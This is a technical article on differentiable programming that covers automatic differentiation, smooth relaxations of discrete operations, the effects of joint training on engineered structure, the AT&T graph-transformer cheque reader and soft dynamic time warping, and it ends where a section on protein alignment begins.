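# Differentiable programming and the fate of engineered structure under joint training

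## How an algorithm is made differentiable, and what training might change

Differentiable programming is the practice of writing programs so that a computer can tune their parameters from data by gradient-based optimization, the method that trains neural networks. Such a program may contain a neural network, but also a sorting routine, a shortest-path search, a physics simulator or a renderer, which turns a description of a scene into an image. In *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, Blondel and Roulet (2024) define differentiable programming as a paradigm in which software can automatically differentiate a complex program from end to end, including its branches, loops and data structures. They add that the field involves more than calculating derivatives, since much of its research goes into redesigning ordinary operations whose derivatives would otherwise be useless. They trace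 the name to essays by Olah in 2015 and Dalrymple in 2016, but the practice is older. Graph transformer networks, an early example, read bank cheques in the 1990s.

A shortest-path search has been proven to return a shortest path, and anyone can check the road lengths it takes as input. A neural network has neither property, but it can recognise a road in a photograph, which no one knows how to write down as rules. Petersen (2022), in *Learning with Differentiable Algorithms*, expects a combination of the two to be more robust, because part of it is provably correct, and easier to interpret, because an algorithm's inputs usually have a definite meaning. A differentiable module is a classical algorithm rewritten so that gradients can pass through it. Joint training adjusts the parameters of several connected modules at once, by gradient descent on one final loss.

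### Gradient descent and automatic differentiation

A loss is a single number that measures how far a program's output lies from the desired output. Its derivative with respect to a parameter w is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameter a little way against that derivative:

new w = w − η × (derivative of the loss at w)

where η is a small positive number, the step size. Take the loss (w − 3)², starting from w = 0 with η = 0.1. The derivative is −6, so w moves to 0.6; there the derivative is −4.8, so w moves to 1.08, and the sequence closes in on 3. With many parameters the procedure is the same, and the gradient is the list of derivatives, one for each parameter. Methods that do without derivatives cope with perhaps ten parameters, by Blondel and Roulet's estimate, while gradient methods handle billions.

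The derivatives of a long program come from the chain rule. If b changes 2 times as fast as a, and c changes 3 times as fast as b, then c changes 6 times as fast as a. Any program executes a sequence of elementary operations, such as additions, products and logarithms, and each has a known derivative. Automatic differentiation applies the chain rule to the operations the program actually executed.

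*Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (Dawid, Arnold and colleagues, 2022), a set of lecture notes, works through the function y = ln(x₁) + cos(x₂) − x₁x₂ at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. A forward run gives y ≈ −0.767 and stores the intermediate values. A backward run then starts from y and multiplies derivatives back to the inputs. The input x₂ affects y through the cosine and the product, which contribute −0.841 and −2 to the derivative, for a total of −2.841. For x₁, the logarithm contributes 0.5 and the product −1, for a total of −0.5.

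One backward run computes both derivatives, and one run would also be enough for a million. This is why the backward variant, or reverse mode, dominates machine learning. According to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), computing the full gradient of a single-number output takes less than six times as many operations as the function itself, and typically two to three times as many. Estimating the same gradient by changing each of a million parameters slightly, one at a time, would take a million and one runs. However, reverse mode can require a lot of memory because the backward run needs the stored intermediate values. In the worst case, storage grows in proportion to the number of operations, which is a burden for a simulator that takes many thousands of time steps.

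### A return to structure, or the end of readable code

Advocates of differentiable programming disagree about what kind of program it produces. In *What Is Differentiable Programming?* (2019), Mike Innes, writing for the developers of the Flux machine-learning library, presented it as a move away from deep learning's ever more heavily parameterised models and towards simpler ones that exploit the structure of a problem. Innes's examples are physics engines and ray tracers placed inside a learning system. The parameters of such components usually have a physical interpretation, so a model that estimates them also describes the world in terms a person can read.

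Dawid and colleagues hold that the benefits come with a loss of interpretability, because optimization leaves code that works well but that a human can hardly read. The worry goes back at least to Andrej Karpathy's essay *Software 2.0* (2017), in which he predicted that many fields would have to choose between a 90% accurate model that people understand and a 99% accurate one that they don't. Karpathy also counted it as an advantage that separately trained modules can "meld into an optimal whole" once gradients flow through all of them, but this is a drawback for anyone who wants the modules to stay separate.

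Neither side offers an experiment, and they are partly discussing different programs. Innes starts from a simulator with a few meaningful parameters, while Karpathy starts from a large neural network that never had meaningful parameters. Dawid and colleagues also describe a hybrid in which scientific knowledge fixes most of the program and training supplies only the missing part. The real disagreement is about such hybrids, where one loss adjusts the readable parts and the trained parts together.

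### Four ways to obtain a gradient

The simplest approach is to differentiate the code as written. For the minimum of 1 and 2, a slight increase in the first input raises the result by the same amount and a slight change in the second has no effect, so the gradient is (1, 0). This is correct, but the larger input gets no training signal, even if it is larger by only a thousandth. When the inputs are equal, the derivative does not exist, and the software uses a convention.

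Operations that output a decision pose a worse problem for differentiation. As Petersen explains, an if-statement is constant on either side of its threshold, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2026) lists rounding, comparison and indexing among the common operations with this defect. In a shortest-path search, the length of the best route has a useful derivative with respect to the road lengths (1 for each road on the route, 0 for the rest), but the choice of roads has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also lists chaotic dynamics and changing topologies as obstacles, and points out that a derivative describes only the simulator as specified, even if the simulator is wrong.

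A relaxation replaces the offending operation with a smooth one that approximates it. For the minimum of several numbers a, the usual choice is

soft-min = −g × log(sum of exp(−a/g))

where g is the temperature, the number that sets how smooth the relaxation is. For the inputs 1 and 2 at g = 1, the two exponentials are 0.368 and 0.135, their sum is 0.503, and the result is about 0.687. The derivative with respect to each input is that input's share of the sum, here 0.73 and 0.27, so the loser now receives about a quarter of the gradient.

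| Temperature g | Soft-min of 1 and 2 | Weight on 1 | Weight on 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.991 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.687 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.937 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.999995 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |
| hard minimum | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The soft minimum lies below all of its inputs, whereas the true minimum always equals one of them. At g = 5 the soft minimum is negative although both inputs are positive. Blondel and Roulet's bound for the soft maximum implies that the soft minimum of n numbers is at most g × log(n) below the true one. Lowering the temperature g reduces this error, but it also reduces the gradient that reaches the larger inputs. Paulus and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness to the original function and informative gradients, and no setting of g avoids it. Many systems train with the smooth module and then run the discrete one, and the difference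 in behaviour between the two is called the discretization gap.

Straight-through estimation, a popular technique, computes the output with the original operation and the gradient with the smooth one. This keeps impossible intermediate values out of a simulation, but the gradient belongs to a different function from the one that ran. The gradient can also vanish. Paulus and colleagues give the example of the product of max(0, x) and max(0, y) when both inputs are negative. Each factor has a usable soft gradient, but the product rule multiplies it by the hard value of the other factor, which is zero. They fix this by applying straight-through estimation once to the whole product.

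The choice of algorithm also affects what its relaxation computes, even when the alternatives are interchangeable in ordinary use. The Bellman–Ford and Dijkstra algorithms return the same shortest paths, but Bellman–Ford repeatedly takes minima over all roads, while Dijkstra repeatedly picks the nearest unvisited junction. Petersen considers Bellman–Ford a good candidate for smoothing its internal operations, but thinks it would be better to leave Dijkstra unchanged and smooth its inputs.

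Many algorithms search for a number that satisfies an equation, and the derivative can then be computed from the equation itself. For example, a square-root routine looks for the x with x² = θ. Differentiating both sides with respect to θ gives 2x × dx/dθ = 1, so at θ = 4, where x = 2, the derivative is 1/4. This method, called implicit differentiation, does not use the steps by which the routine reached 2, so they need not be stored. It requires that the routine has reached a solution and that the equation determines that solution locally (at θ = 0 the formula would divide by zero).

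Finally, one can add random noise to the inputs, run the unmodified program many times and differentiate the average result. The result of a single run may jump as an input changes, but the average changes smoothly, because a small shift in the input only changes how often the jump occurs. If the inputs are 1 and 2, and an independent draw of Gumbel noise (a distribution from the statistics of extreme values) with mean zero and unit temperature is subtracted from each, the hard minimum of the two noisy numbers averages 0.687, and the first is the smaller 73% of the time. Adding this noise is therefore equivalent to smoothing the minimum, and the weights in the table are how often each input is the smaller.

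Most programs allow no such formula, so the gradient has to be estimated from samples. The gradient of the smoothed program at an input μ is the average of f(μ + σZ) × Z/σ, where f is the original program, Z is standard Gaussian noise and σ sets the width of the smoothing. This expression uses only the outputs of f, so it works even when the program's code can't be inspected. The estimates vary widely, though subtracting f(μ) from each output helps reduce the variation. Blondel and Roulet also note that the estimate is unbiased for the smoothed function but biased for the original, so here too the gradient is for an approximation of the program the engineer wrote.

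### What joint training can change

Once gradients pass through every module, training on the final loss can change any parameter in the system. How this affects an engineered property depends on what made that property hold before training.

Some properties are guaranteed by construction, meaning that they hold for every value of the trained parameters, and reading the code is enough to verify them. For example, the weights of the soft minimum are positive and sum to one for any input, so training cannot produce a negative weight. Innes's essay describes a hypothetical drone flight planner in which a neural network can make only provably small adjustments to a reliable explicit program. One could build this by passing the network's output through a function that stays between −1 and 1 and multiplying the result by half a metre. The path would then stay within half a metre of the explicit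 plan, however badly the training went.

Other properties hold only while the parameters stay in a certain range or relation, and these are guarantees by parameter value. For example, gradient descent on the function w² multiplies w by (1 − 2η) at each step, where η is the step size. The sequence shrinks to the minimum at zero if η is between 0 and 1, but grows without limit if η is above 1. If an engineer places this optimizer inside a larger system and makes η trainable, the convergence proof remains valid, but it covers the trained system only if η ends up between 0 and 1. Someone has to either check the trained value or restrict η in the code so that it cannot leave that range, which turns the guarantee into one by construction.

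Nothing similar protects the meaning of an interface, the quantity that one module passes to the next, such as a character score, a cost or a soil-moisture value. Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, observed that the layout of a modular network only suggests the role its designer intended for each module, and that "nothing enforces that a specific module actually learns" that role.

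To study a related difficulty, the effort of training, Glasmachers chained small networks of 94 weights each and trained the whole chain to reproduce its input, one of ten symbols. Each additional network multiplied the training time by about ten, and with five networks, eight out of ten runs had not succeeded after a billion gradient computations. The networks started from random weights, so the result is weak evidence about an algorithm that works from the outset. The set-up does illustrate his remark about roles, because the loss required only that the whole chain copy its input. The first network could have swapped two symbols as long as a later one swapped them back.

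The same thing can happen next to a hand-written module. In an invented example, a network reads a map and outputs the length of a route in kilometres, and the module divides this length by a fixed speed to predict the travel time. The true length is 20 km and traffic moves at 40 km/h, so the trip takes 30 minutes. But the module uses a speed of 50 km/h, so when the network outputs the correct 20 km, the system predicts 24 minutes. With the squared error in minutes as the loss, the derivative with respect to the length is 2 × (24 − 30) × 1.2 = −14.4, so gradient descent increases the length. The error disappears when the network outputs 25 km, since 25 km at 50 km/h takes 30 minutes. If the same speed error applies to every route, the network ends up overstating every length by a quarter.

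This is compensation, in which one trained module shifts its output away from its intended meaning to offset an error in another module. Testing the travel times won't reveal the problem, because they are correct. It appears when somebody uses the length for another purpose, such as a fuel estimate, which comes out 25% too high. It also appears when an engineer corrects the speed to 40 km/h, because the system then predicts 37.5 minutes, which is less accurate than its prediction before the correction.

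Making the speed trainable does not solve this problem. Lengths of 20 km at 40 km/h, 25 km at 50 km/h and 30 km at 60 km/h all give 30 minutes, so the speed is not identifiable from travel times alone. Measuring the interface itself would settle the matter, for instance by driving a few of the routes with an odometer and comparing the readings with the network's lengths. The same readings could also go into the loss as a second target, which would keep the network's output in kilometres and leave the error in the speed, where an engineer could find it.

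## Reading bank cheques with trainable graphs

In the 1990s banks paid people to key in the amounts on cheques, and a machine could save them money without being perfect. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) put the break-even point at reading half of all cheques with less than 1% error and sending the rest to human operators. The first serious reader from their group at AT&T handled about 30% of cheques at that error rate. Trial and error had raised this to 40% by the end of 1994, when progress stopped (Bottou, Bengio and Le Cun, *Document Analysis with Transducers*, 1996).

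Part of the difficulty was that early modules made final decisions before later ones ran. A patch of ink is more likely to be the amount if its characters spell an amount, but the module that located the amount could not use this evidence, because the character recognizer came later. In a redesign that began in 1995, modules passed on many hypotheses, each with a score, and the system chose among them only at the end. The hypotheses travelled from module to module in the form of graphs. LeCun and colleagues named such modules graph transformers, and the whole system a graph transformer network. (The name has nothing to do with the transformer networks behind today's language models.)

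### From the image to the amount

A graph in this system consists of nodes and one-way arcs between them. Each arc carries data, such as an image or a character, and a penalty, which is low if the hypothesis looks good. A path from the start node to the end node is one complete hypothesis, and its penalty is the sum of its arcs' penalties.

The first module locates the amount on the cheque. Personal cheques have the amount in a standard place, but business cheques have no standard layout, and a date or a cheque number can look like an amount. The module therefore uses conventional image analysis to pick out several candidate rectangles and creates an arc for each, with a penalty that depends on the rectangle's position, size and proportions.

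The segmenter then cuts the ink in each rectangle into pieces. One of its rules drops lines from the top of the image. A line that hits ink follows the contour downwards and cuts straight through where it can't descend. The rules make more cuts than necessary to improve the chance that the right ones are among them. The resulting graph has arcs for single pieces and for groups of neighbouring pieces that could form a character, and every path through a rectangle's part of the graph uses all of that rectangle's ink exactly once.

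The character recognizer, a convolutional neural network called LeNet-5 with about 60,000 trainable weights, processes the image on each arc. It outputs a penalty for each of 95 printable characters and for a rubbish class, which covers fragments and unknown symbols. Each arc is then replaced by 96 arcs, one per class, and each class's penalty is added to the original arc's penalty.

Most paths now spell nonsense, so the system checks them against a grammar, a second graph whose paths spell all the well-formed amounts. An operation called composition keeps only the readings that appear in both graphs. It works as if a token stood on the start node of each graph and the two tokens could move only together, along arcs with the same character. Each joint move creates an arc in a new graph, and its penalty is the sum of the penalties on the two original arcs. The Viterbi algorithm then finds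 the path with the lowest total penalty, and the characters on that path are the system's answer.

### The shortest path and its gradient

The Viterbi algorithm is a shortest-path method for graphs without cycles. For each node n it computes v(n), the lowest penalty of any path from the start to n:

v(start) = 0

v(n) = minimum, over all arcs a that enter n, of v(source of a) + c(a)

where c(a) is the penalty of arc a. The algorithm visits a node only after all of that node's predecessors, and it records which arc gave the minimum. Following these records back from the end node recovers the path.

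In an invented example, the segmenter has cut a handwritten 4 into two pieces, and the graph has three nodes: start, middle and end. The left piece alone reads as a 6 with penalty 0.9, and the right piece alone as a 1 with penalty 0.3. Both pieces together read as a 4 with penalty 1.4, or as a 9 with penalty 2.0. So v(middle) is 0.9, and v(end) is the minimum of 0.9 + 0.3, 1.4 and 2.0. The minimum is 1.2, from the path through the middle node, so the system wrongly reads 61 instead of 4.

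As with road lengths in a shortest-path search, the derivative of v(end) with respect to each penalty is 1 if the penalty is on the best path (the 6 and the 1) and 0 if it is not (the 4 and the 9). LeCun and colleagues point out that this discrete search can be differentiated because it consists entirely of additions and minima, which have derivatives everywhere except at ties.

The characters on the best path have no useful derivative, so a loss that counted misread characters would provide no training signal. The training criteria therefore use only penalties. To bring in the correct amount, one module removes every path that does not spell it, and the remaining paths form the constrained graph. This training does not require anyone to mark by hand where one character ends and the next begins.

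### Four training criteria

Viterbi training minimizes the penalty of the best path in the constrained graph. In the example, the only path in that graph is the 4, so the loss is 1.4, and gradient descent lowers the penalty of the 4 without acting on the others.

Discriminative Viterbi training subtracts the penalty of the best path in the full graph, which makes the loss 1.4 − 1.2 = 0.2. Gradient descent now lowers the penalty of the 4 and raises those of the 6 and the 1. If an arc lies on both paths, its two contributions cancel. If training could move the penalties directly, one step of size 0.1 would bring the 4 to 1.3 and the 61 to 1.4. The system would then read the image correctly. Learning would stop because the loss would be zero, even though the wrong answer's penalty would be only 0.1 higher than the right one's. LeCun and colleagues consider this lack of a margin the main problem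 with the criterion.

The two forward criteria replace each minimum in the recursion with the soft minimum at temperature 1, so every path contributes to the result. The same substitution makes sequence alignment trainable. Forward training minimizes the soft-minimum penalty of the constrained graph, which matters if several segmentations spell the same answer. If two paths spelled 4 with a penalty of 1.4 each, their combined penalty would be 1.4 − log 2 ≈ 0.71, and 4 would have a lower penalty than 61. Only one path in the example spells 4, so forward training and Viterbi training coincide.

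Discriminative forward training subtracts the soft-minimum penalty of the full graph from that of the paths that give the correct answer. Suppose the graph has three paths, with penalties of 1.2, 1.4 and 2.0, and only the second gives the correct answer. The soft-minimum penalty of the full graph is 0.381, so the loss is 1.4 − 0.381 = 1.019. The system's estimate of the probability of the correct answer is exp(−1.019), or 0.36.

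| Arc | Penalty | Gradient: Viterbi and forward | Gradient: discriminative Viterbi | Gradient: discriminative forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (left piece) | 0.9 | 0 | −1 | −0.44 |
| 1 (right piece) | 0.3 | 0 | −1 | −0.44 |
| 4 (both pieces) | 1.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 9 (both pieces) | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |

Of the four criteria, only this one raises the penalty of the 9. Its gradient also continues to widen the gap after the right answer becomes the most probable. After the single step described above, the 4 would be ahead with a probability of only 0.42, so training would continue to raise it. The AT&T group used this criterion for its cheque reader.

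### The collapse problem

Viterbi training and forward training both lower the penalty for the right answer, but neither requires high penalties for wrong answers. A recognizer that gave every character a low penalty on every image would therefore have a low loss and still be useless. LeCun and colleagues call this the collapse problem.

Whether it can happen depends on the recognizer's output layer. LeNet-5 turns an image into 84 numbers and gives each character a penalty equal to the squared distance between those numbers and the character's own 84-number code. The designers chose the codes by hand, drawing each character as a stylized 7-by-12-pixel bitmap with values of 1 and −1. Characters that are easy to confuse, such as the letter O and zero, therefore have similar codes and get similar penalties, so the choice between them depends on the grammar.

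Suppose, in a smaller case, that there are only two characters, A and B, which are equally common, and the network outputs a single number x. The code for A is 1 and the code for B is −1. If x is the same for every image, the average penalty of the correct character is lowest at x = 0, where it equals 1. The network can do better only by telling A from B. But if training can also adjust the codes, then with x at 0, gradient descent moves both codes towards 0 and the loss falls to zero. A network that tells the characters apart has a higher loss than this collapsed solution, because real handwriting varies and there will always be some distance between the network's outputs and the codes.

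Fixing the codes rules out this solution, because one output cannot be at distance zero from two different codes. But a constant output is still a flat spot in the loss, and LeCun and colleagues warn that gradient descent is easily drawn to it and has great difficulty escaping.

The other remedy is a discriminative loss. In the two-character case, the collapsed system gives A and B equal penalties, so its discriminative forward loss is log 2, about 0.69. A network that outputs 1 for A and −1 for B, with the original codes, has a loss of about 0.02. Discriminative Viterbi training gives weaker protection because its loss is the difference between the penalties of the correct path and the best path, which is zero if every penalty is zero. LeCun and colleagues write in one passage that this criterion can avoid the collapse problem and in another, more cautiously, that it reduces the risk.

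Hidden Markov models, the statistical models then standard in speech recognition, avoid collapse because their probabilities must sum to one, so raising the probability of one input lowers the probability of others. Neural network scores have no such constraint. The 84 numbers keep their intended meaning only while the codes on the other side of the interface stay fixed. If training can change both sides, only the loss can prevent them from settling on something meaningless, and the plain Viterbi loss does not prevent this.

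### What joint training gained

The best measurements come from another system by the same group, which read words written with a pen on a computer. The designers first trained a recognizer similar to LeNet-5 on about 100,000 isolated characters, with the codes fixed. They then trained all the parameters together, including the codes, on 3,500 whole words with the discriminative forward loss. The test set contained 881 lower-case words by other writers. One version cut words into candidate characters, as the cheque reader does, while the other slid the network along the uncut word and scored every position.

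| System | Dictionary | Word error before → after joint training | Character error before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding network | none | 38% → 26% | 12.4% → 8.2% |
| Segmentation | none | 22.5% → 17% | 8.5% → 6.3% |
| Segmentation | 25,461 words | 4.6% → 3.2% | 2.0% → 1.4% |

Joint training removed between 24% and 32% of the word errors, and the codes adapted without collapsing, although nothing in the loss tied them to their original bitmaps. However, the second phase also added new data, so some of the gain may be due to the extra 3,500 words. A stricter comparison would have trained the recognizer separately on characters cut from those same words. People would then have had to label every wrong cut too, which is tedious and hard to do consistently. For example, the right half of a 4 could be labelled as a 1 or as not a character at all. Joint training avoids this labelling, which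 is one of its main attractions.

The cheque results are more famous but are much weaker evidence for joint training. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, the new reader got 82% right and 1% wrong and rejected 17%. Its predecessor got 68% right with the same error rate. LeCun and colleagues attribute the improvement to a larger recognizer trained on more data, better use of the grammar, and the ease with which the team could test and adjust heuristics. They call the importance of global training, their term for joint training, "only minor" because it covered a small subset of the parameters. *Graph Transformer Networks for Image Recognition* (Bottou and Le Cun, 2005) identifies these as the last layer of the network and the factors that scale the grammar's scores. The team did not train the rest jointly because it had only a few thousand cheque images.

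Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio report in *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks* that their system read 50% of a mixture of business and personal cheques correctly, rejected 49% and misread 1%, which was enough to make it profitable. Bottou and colleagues attribute the rise from 40% to about 50% correct to a change unrelated to gradients. The old reader erased printed boxes and underlines before it segmented the image, and this cleanup caused many errors that received high scores. The graph architecture allowed the team to switch most of the cleanup off. The cheque reader is therefore good evidence for postponing decisions. It was also a commercial success. Banks began using it in June 1996, and Bottou reports in *Graph Transducer Networks explained* that it processed about a billion cheques a year for more than a decade.

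### What stayed readable and what training never reached

Two engineered properties of the reader hold for any weights: the Viterbi algorithm returns the path with the lowest penalty, and composition ensures that this path spells a well-formed amount. An engineer can also trace a misreading through the graphs to the stage where the correct reading began to score worse than the wrong one, because every arc still carries its image or character and its penalty.

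The meaning of the penalties is less stable. Bottou and colleagues deliberately did not convert them into probabilities at each stage. A stray vertical stroke may match a 1 poorly and every other digit worse, and if its scores had to sum to one, the poor match would become a confident 1. They also wanted global training to "bias certain stages in order to compensate the weaknesses of other stages". After such training, a low penalty for a 3 means that reading the segment as a 3 tends to produce the correct amount, which is not quite the same as the segment looking like a 3. The difference does no harm until someone replaces the segmenter or moves the recognizer to another system. The modules then need retuning, which Bottou and colleagues give as another reason for automatic training. The shift was probably small in the cheque reader, since most of its weights took no part in global training.

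The rejection score, which determines whether a cheque goes to a human operator, is the probability of the system's answer among the readings in the graph. To compute it, the system treats its own answer as correct and exponentiates the negative of the discriminative forward loss. In the example, the answer 61 scores exp(−(1.2 − 0.381)), or 0.44, and a cautious bank would reject it. This calculation assumes that the cheque bears an amount and that the right reading is one of the candidates.

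The segmentation heuristics determine whether the correct reading is among the candidates, and gradient descent never changed them. Training can adjust the penalty of a cut that the segmenter proposes, but a cut it misses has no arc and therefore no gradient. LeCun and colleagues treat a missing arc as one with a very large penalty, and they do not train the thresholds that decide whether an arc exists. In practice, they sent gradients back only as far as the segmenter. According to Bottou and Le Cun, the team copied the parameters of the field locator and the segmenter from the earlier, hand-tuned reader.

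### Toolkits for differentiable transducers

The graph code in the AT&T reader took up 25,000 of its 200,000 lines. Later libraries provide similar operations ready-made, mostly for weighted finite-state transducers. These are graphs in which each arc has an input symbol, an output symbol and a weight, so that a path converts one string into another. *Differentiable Weighted Finite-State Transducers* (Hannun, Pratap and colleagues, 2020) presents one such library, GTN, named after graph transformer networks. It is less general than those networks because its arcs can carry only symbols from a finite list, not images. Its users build a loss from two graphs, one constrained to the correct answer and one not, as in discriminative forward training. To change an assumption about spelling or timing, they edit a graph instead of rewriting optimized code.

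Hannun and colleagues also used transducers as a layer in a neural network that reads handwritten lines. The layer converts letter scores into scores for 200 word pieces, short fragments such as "th", using one small graph for each. Replacing an ordinary convolution with this layer reduced the character error from 20.7% to 19.5%, with 2,048 parameters instead of 79,000. No one labels the letter scores that enter the layer. Their meaning comes from the structure of the graphs, and Hannun and colleagues note that training can recover it only up to an "indistinguishable permutation". If two letters had interchangeable roles in all the graphs, the network could swap them without changing the loss.

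Training through large graphs is slow. In the same experiments, one pass through the training data took 17,939 seconds with a graph of all possible pairs of 1,000 word pieces, compared with 204 seconds with a heavily pruned one. General-purpose automatic differentiation also uses more memory, because it stores every intermediate result of the recursion. In *Fast and General Automatic Differentiation for Finite-State Methods*, Ondel Yang, Corro and colleagues (2026) avoid this by using exponentials to turn a chain of soft minima into an ordinary sum. The derivative for each term then depends only on that term and the final result. In the example of the 4, the gradient of 0.44 for the path 61 can be computed from its penalty, 1.2, and the total, 0.381.

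Ondel Yang and colleagues' library computes gradients orders of magnitude faster than two general-purpose tools. They have used it on graphs with millions of states and hundreds of millions of transitions, but it does not yet run on graphics processors. The library also handles the hard minimum in the Viterbi algorithm. The derivative does not exist where arcs tie, so they divide the gradient equally among the tied arcs.

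## Sequence alignment trained together with the model that uses it

The recursion that finds the best path through the cheque reader's graph is a form of dynamic programming. Dynamic programming can also align sequences, matching the elements of one to the corresponding elements of the other. Early speech recognizers aligned recordings of the same word because speaking pace varies, and biologists align related proteins to see which positions match. Alignment is usually a preprocessing step with hand-chosen settings, so training the model that uses it does not improve it. If gradients can pass through the alignment, it can be trained on that model's loss.

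### Soft dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping (DTW) compares two series, x and y, while allowing either to stretch in time. An alignment starts by pairing their first elements and ends by pairing their last. In between, each step moves forward by one element in x, in y or in both. The cost of an alignment is the sum of the squared differences within its pairs, and the DTW score is the lowest cost of any alignment. The recursion computes r(i, j), the lowest cost of aligning the first i elements of x with the first j elements of y:

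r(i, j) = (xᵢ − yⱼ)² + minimum of r(i−1, j−1), r(i−1, j) and r(i, j−1)

Here r(0, 0) is zero, and all other values of r with a zero index are infinite. Two series of ten elements have 1,462,563 possible alignments, but the recursion computes only 100 values.

The gradient of this score jumps wherever a small change in x makes a different alignment optimal, which is likely to hamper gradient descent. *Soft-DTW* (Cuturi and Blondel, 2017) therefore replaces the minimum with the soft minimum at temperature g. The recursion then computes the soft minimum of the costs of all the alignments without listing them.

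If the cost of pairing xᵢ with yⱼ rises slightly, so does the cost of every alignment that contains this pair. The derivative of the soft minimum with respect to the pairing cost is therefore the total weight of these alignments, which is the probability that an alignment drawn according to the weights pairs xᵢ with yⱼ. The gradient is the table of all these derivatives, and it equals the expected alignment.

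For example, the series (0, 1) can be aligned with itself in three ways. One pairs each element with its own copy and has cost 0. The other two each add a mismatched pair, 0 with 1, and have cost 1. At g = 1 the weights are 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212. Each correct pair appears in all three alignments, so its derivative is 1, while each mismatched pair appears in only one and has derivative 0.212. Cuturi and Blondel compute the whole table of derivatives in one backward pass, which takes about 10,000 steps for two series of 100 elements. The direct recursion for the average alignment would take about 100 million.

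*Differentiable Dynamic Programming for Structured Prediction and Attention* (Mensch and Blondel, 2018) extended this to dynamic programming in general. Every such problem amounts to finding the highest-scoring path through a graph without cycles, and Mensch and Blondel replaced each maximum in the recursion with a smoothed one. They proved that the smoothed score is convex in the arc scores, that it differs from the true maximum by no more than a fixed bound, and that its gradient is an expected path. As the smoothing goes to zero, the expected path approaches a best path.

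These results hold by construction for any arc scores, but the bound can be loose. Soft-DTW lies below the DTW score by at most g times the logarithm of the number of alignments. For two series of ten elements at g = 1, this limit is 14.2. An expected path is an average of valid paths and is usually not valid itself.

Mensch and Blondel found that, within a broad class of methods for smoothing a maximum, only the one based on exponentials gives the same result whether it is applied at each step of the recursion or once over all complete paths. This is a reason to prefer it. A method based on squares loses this equality but gives many paths a weight of exactly zero, which makes the expected alignment easier to inspect.

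### Why a distorted copy can score better than the original

The DTW score is never negative, and it is zero when the two series are equal. Comparing (0, 1) with itself and with a flattened copy shows that soft-DTW has neither property.

| Series compared with (0, 1) | DTW | Soft-DTW, g = 1 | Soft-DTW, g = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | −0.551 | −0.00001 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.02 | −0.616 | 0.020 |

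At g = 1, the flattened copy counts as closer to the original than the original itself does. The soft minimum falls further below the true minimum when several alignments have similar scores. Flattening a series brings its elements closer together, so mismatched pairs differ less and the soft minimum drops.

The expected alignment shows the same effect in the gradient. If x starts as a perfect copy of (0, 1), its first element is paired with the 1 with probability 0.212, so the derivative with respect to that element is 2 × (0 − 1) × 0.212 = −0.42. Gradient descent therefore raises the first element, although it already has the right value, and lowers the second until the series settles at about (0.20, 0.80).

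At g = 0.1 the order in the table is correct, but the minimum is still shifted very slightly towards the flattened series. Blondel, Mensch and Vert (2021), in *Differentiable Divergences Between Time Series*, proved that with squared costs the minimum is never at the original series for any temperature above zero. They note that the smoothing can help remove noise, but a training loss should be lowest when the output is correct.

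Their remedy is to subtract each series' score against itself:

D(x, y) = S(x, y) − ½ S(x, x) − ½ S(y, y)

where S is soft-DTW and D is the soft-DTW divergence. Equal series now get exactly zero. The flattened copy scores −0.720 against itself, so its divergence from (0, 1) is −0.616 + 0.276 + 0.360, or about 0.019, and the original is closer again.

Blondel and colleagues proved that the divergence is never negative, and is zero only for equal series, under two costs. One is the absolute difference between single numbers, and the other is the squared difference with an added logarithmic term. For the ordinary squared difference, which most people use, they proved only that the gradient is zero when the series are equal. Based on numerical tests, they conjecture that the divergence is also never negative, and zero only for equal series, under this cost.

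They also compared the two scores on 84 classification datasets, giving each series the label of its nearest neighbour. The divergence was more accurate than plain soft-DTW, or within 1% of it, on 87% of the datasets. Plain soft-DTW met the same standard against the divergence on 53%. *SURE* (2026) uses the divergence to train robots from demonstrations, in which the same movement may be slower in one recording than in another.

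Timing does matter in some applications, and there the freedom to stretch is a drawback. A forecast that puts a peak two hours late can have a DTW score of zero if the series is flat on both sides of the peak. According to the survey *Deep Time-Series Forecasting in 10 Years* (2026), a loss called Dilate addresses this by penalizing alignments that pair points far apart in time.

Holder and Bagnall (2026), in *Soft-MSM*, smoothed a different alignment score, move-split-merge, which charges an explicit penalty for stretching. The size of the penalty depends on whether a value lies between two others, so smoothing the minimum was not enough. They had to replace this rule with a smooth switch, and they also replaced absolute differences with squared ones. As a result, Soft-MSM does not return to the original score as the temperature goes to zero, but to a variant with squared differences. The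 original is a true distance, whereas Soft-MSM gives even two copies of (0, 0) a negative score. A correction like that of Blondel and colleagues sets the score of equal series to zero, but nobody has proved that the corrected score is never negative. (Holder and Bagnall describe this as settled for soft-DTW with squared costs, but the 2021 proof does not cover that case.)

To test how much the temperature matters, they also averaged groups of ten series by minimizing the smooth score, then judged the averages by the corresponding hard score. The table shows how often these averages beat those from a standard method built on the hard alignment.

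| Temperature | Soft-DTW better, % of datasets | Soft-MSM better, % of datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 7.3 |
| 0.1 | 48.6 | 94.5 |
| 0.01 | 86.2 | 97.2 |
| 0.001 | 93.6 | 97.2 |

At temperature 1, the discretization gap outweighs the benefit of a smooth gradient on nearly every dataset. At temperature 0.001, the gap is small, and the gradient method still finds better averages than the methods without smoothing.

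### A protein alignment trained with a simple contact model

So far the series were given and only the alignment was soft. In *End-to-end learning of multiple sequence alignments with differentiable Smith–Waterman*, Petti, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022) trained the scores that determine the alignment, using the loss of a downstream model.

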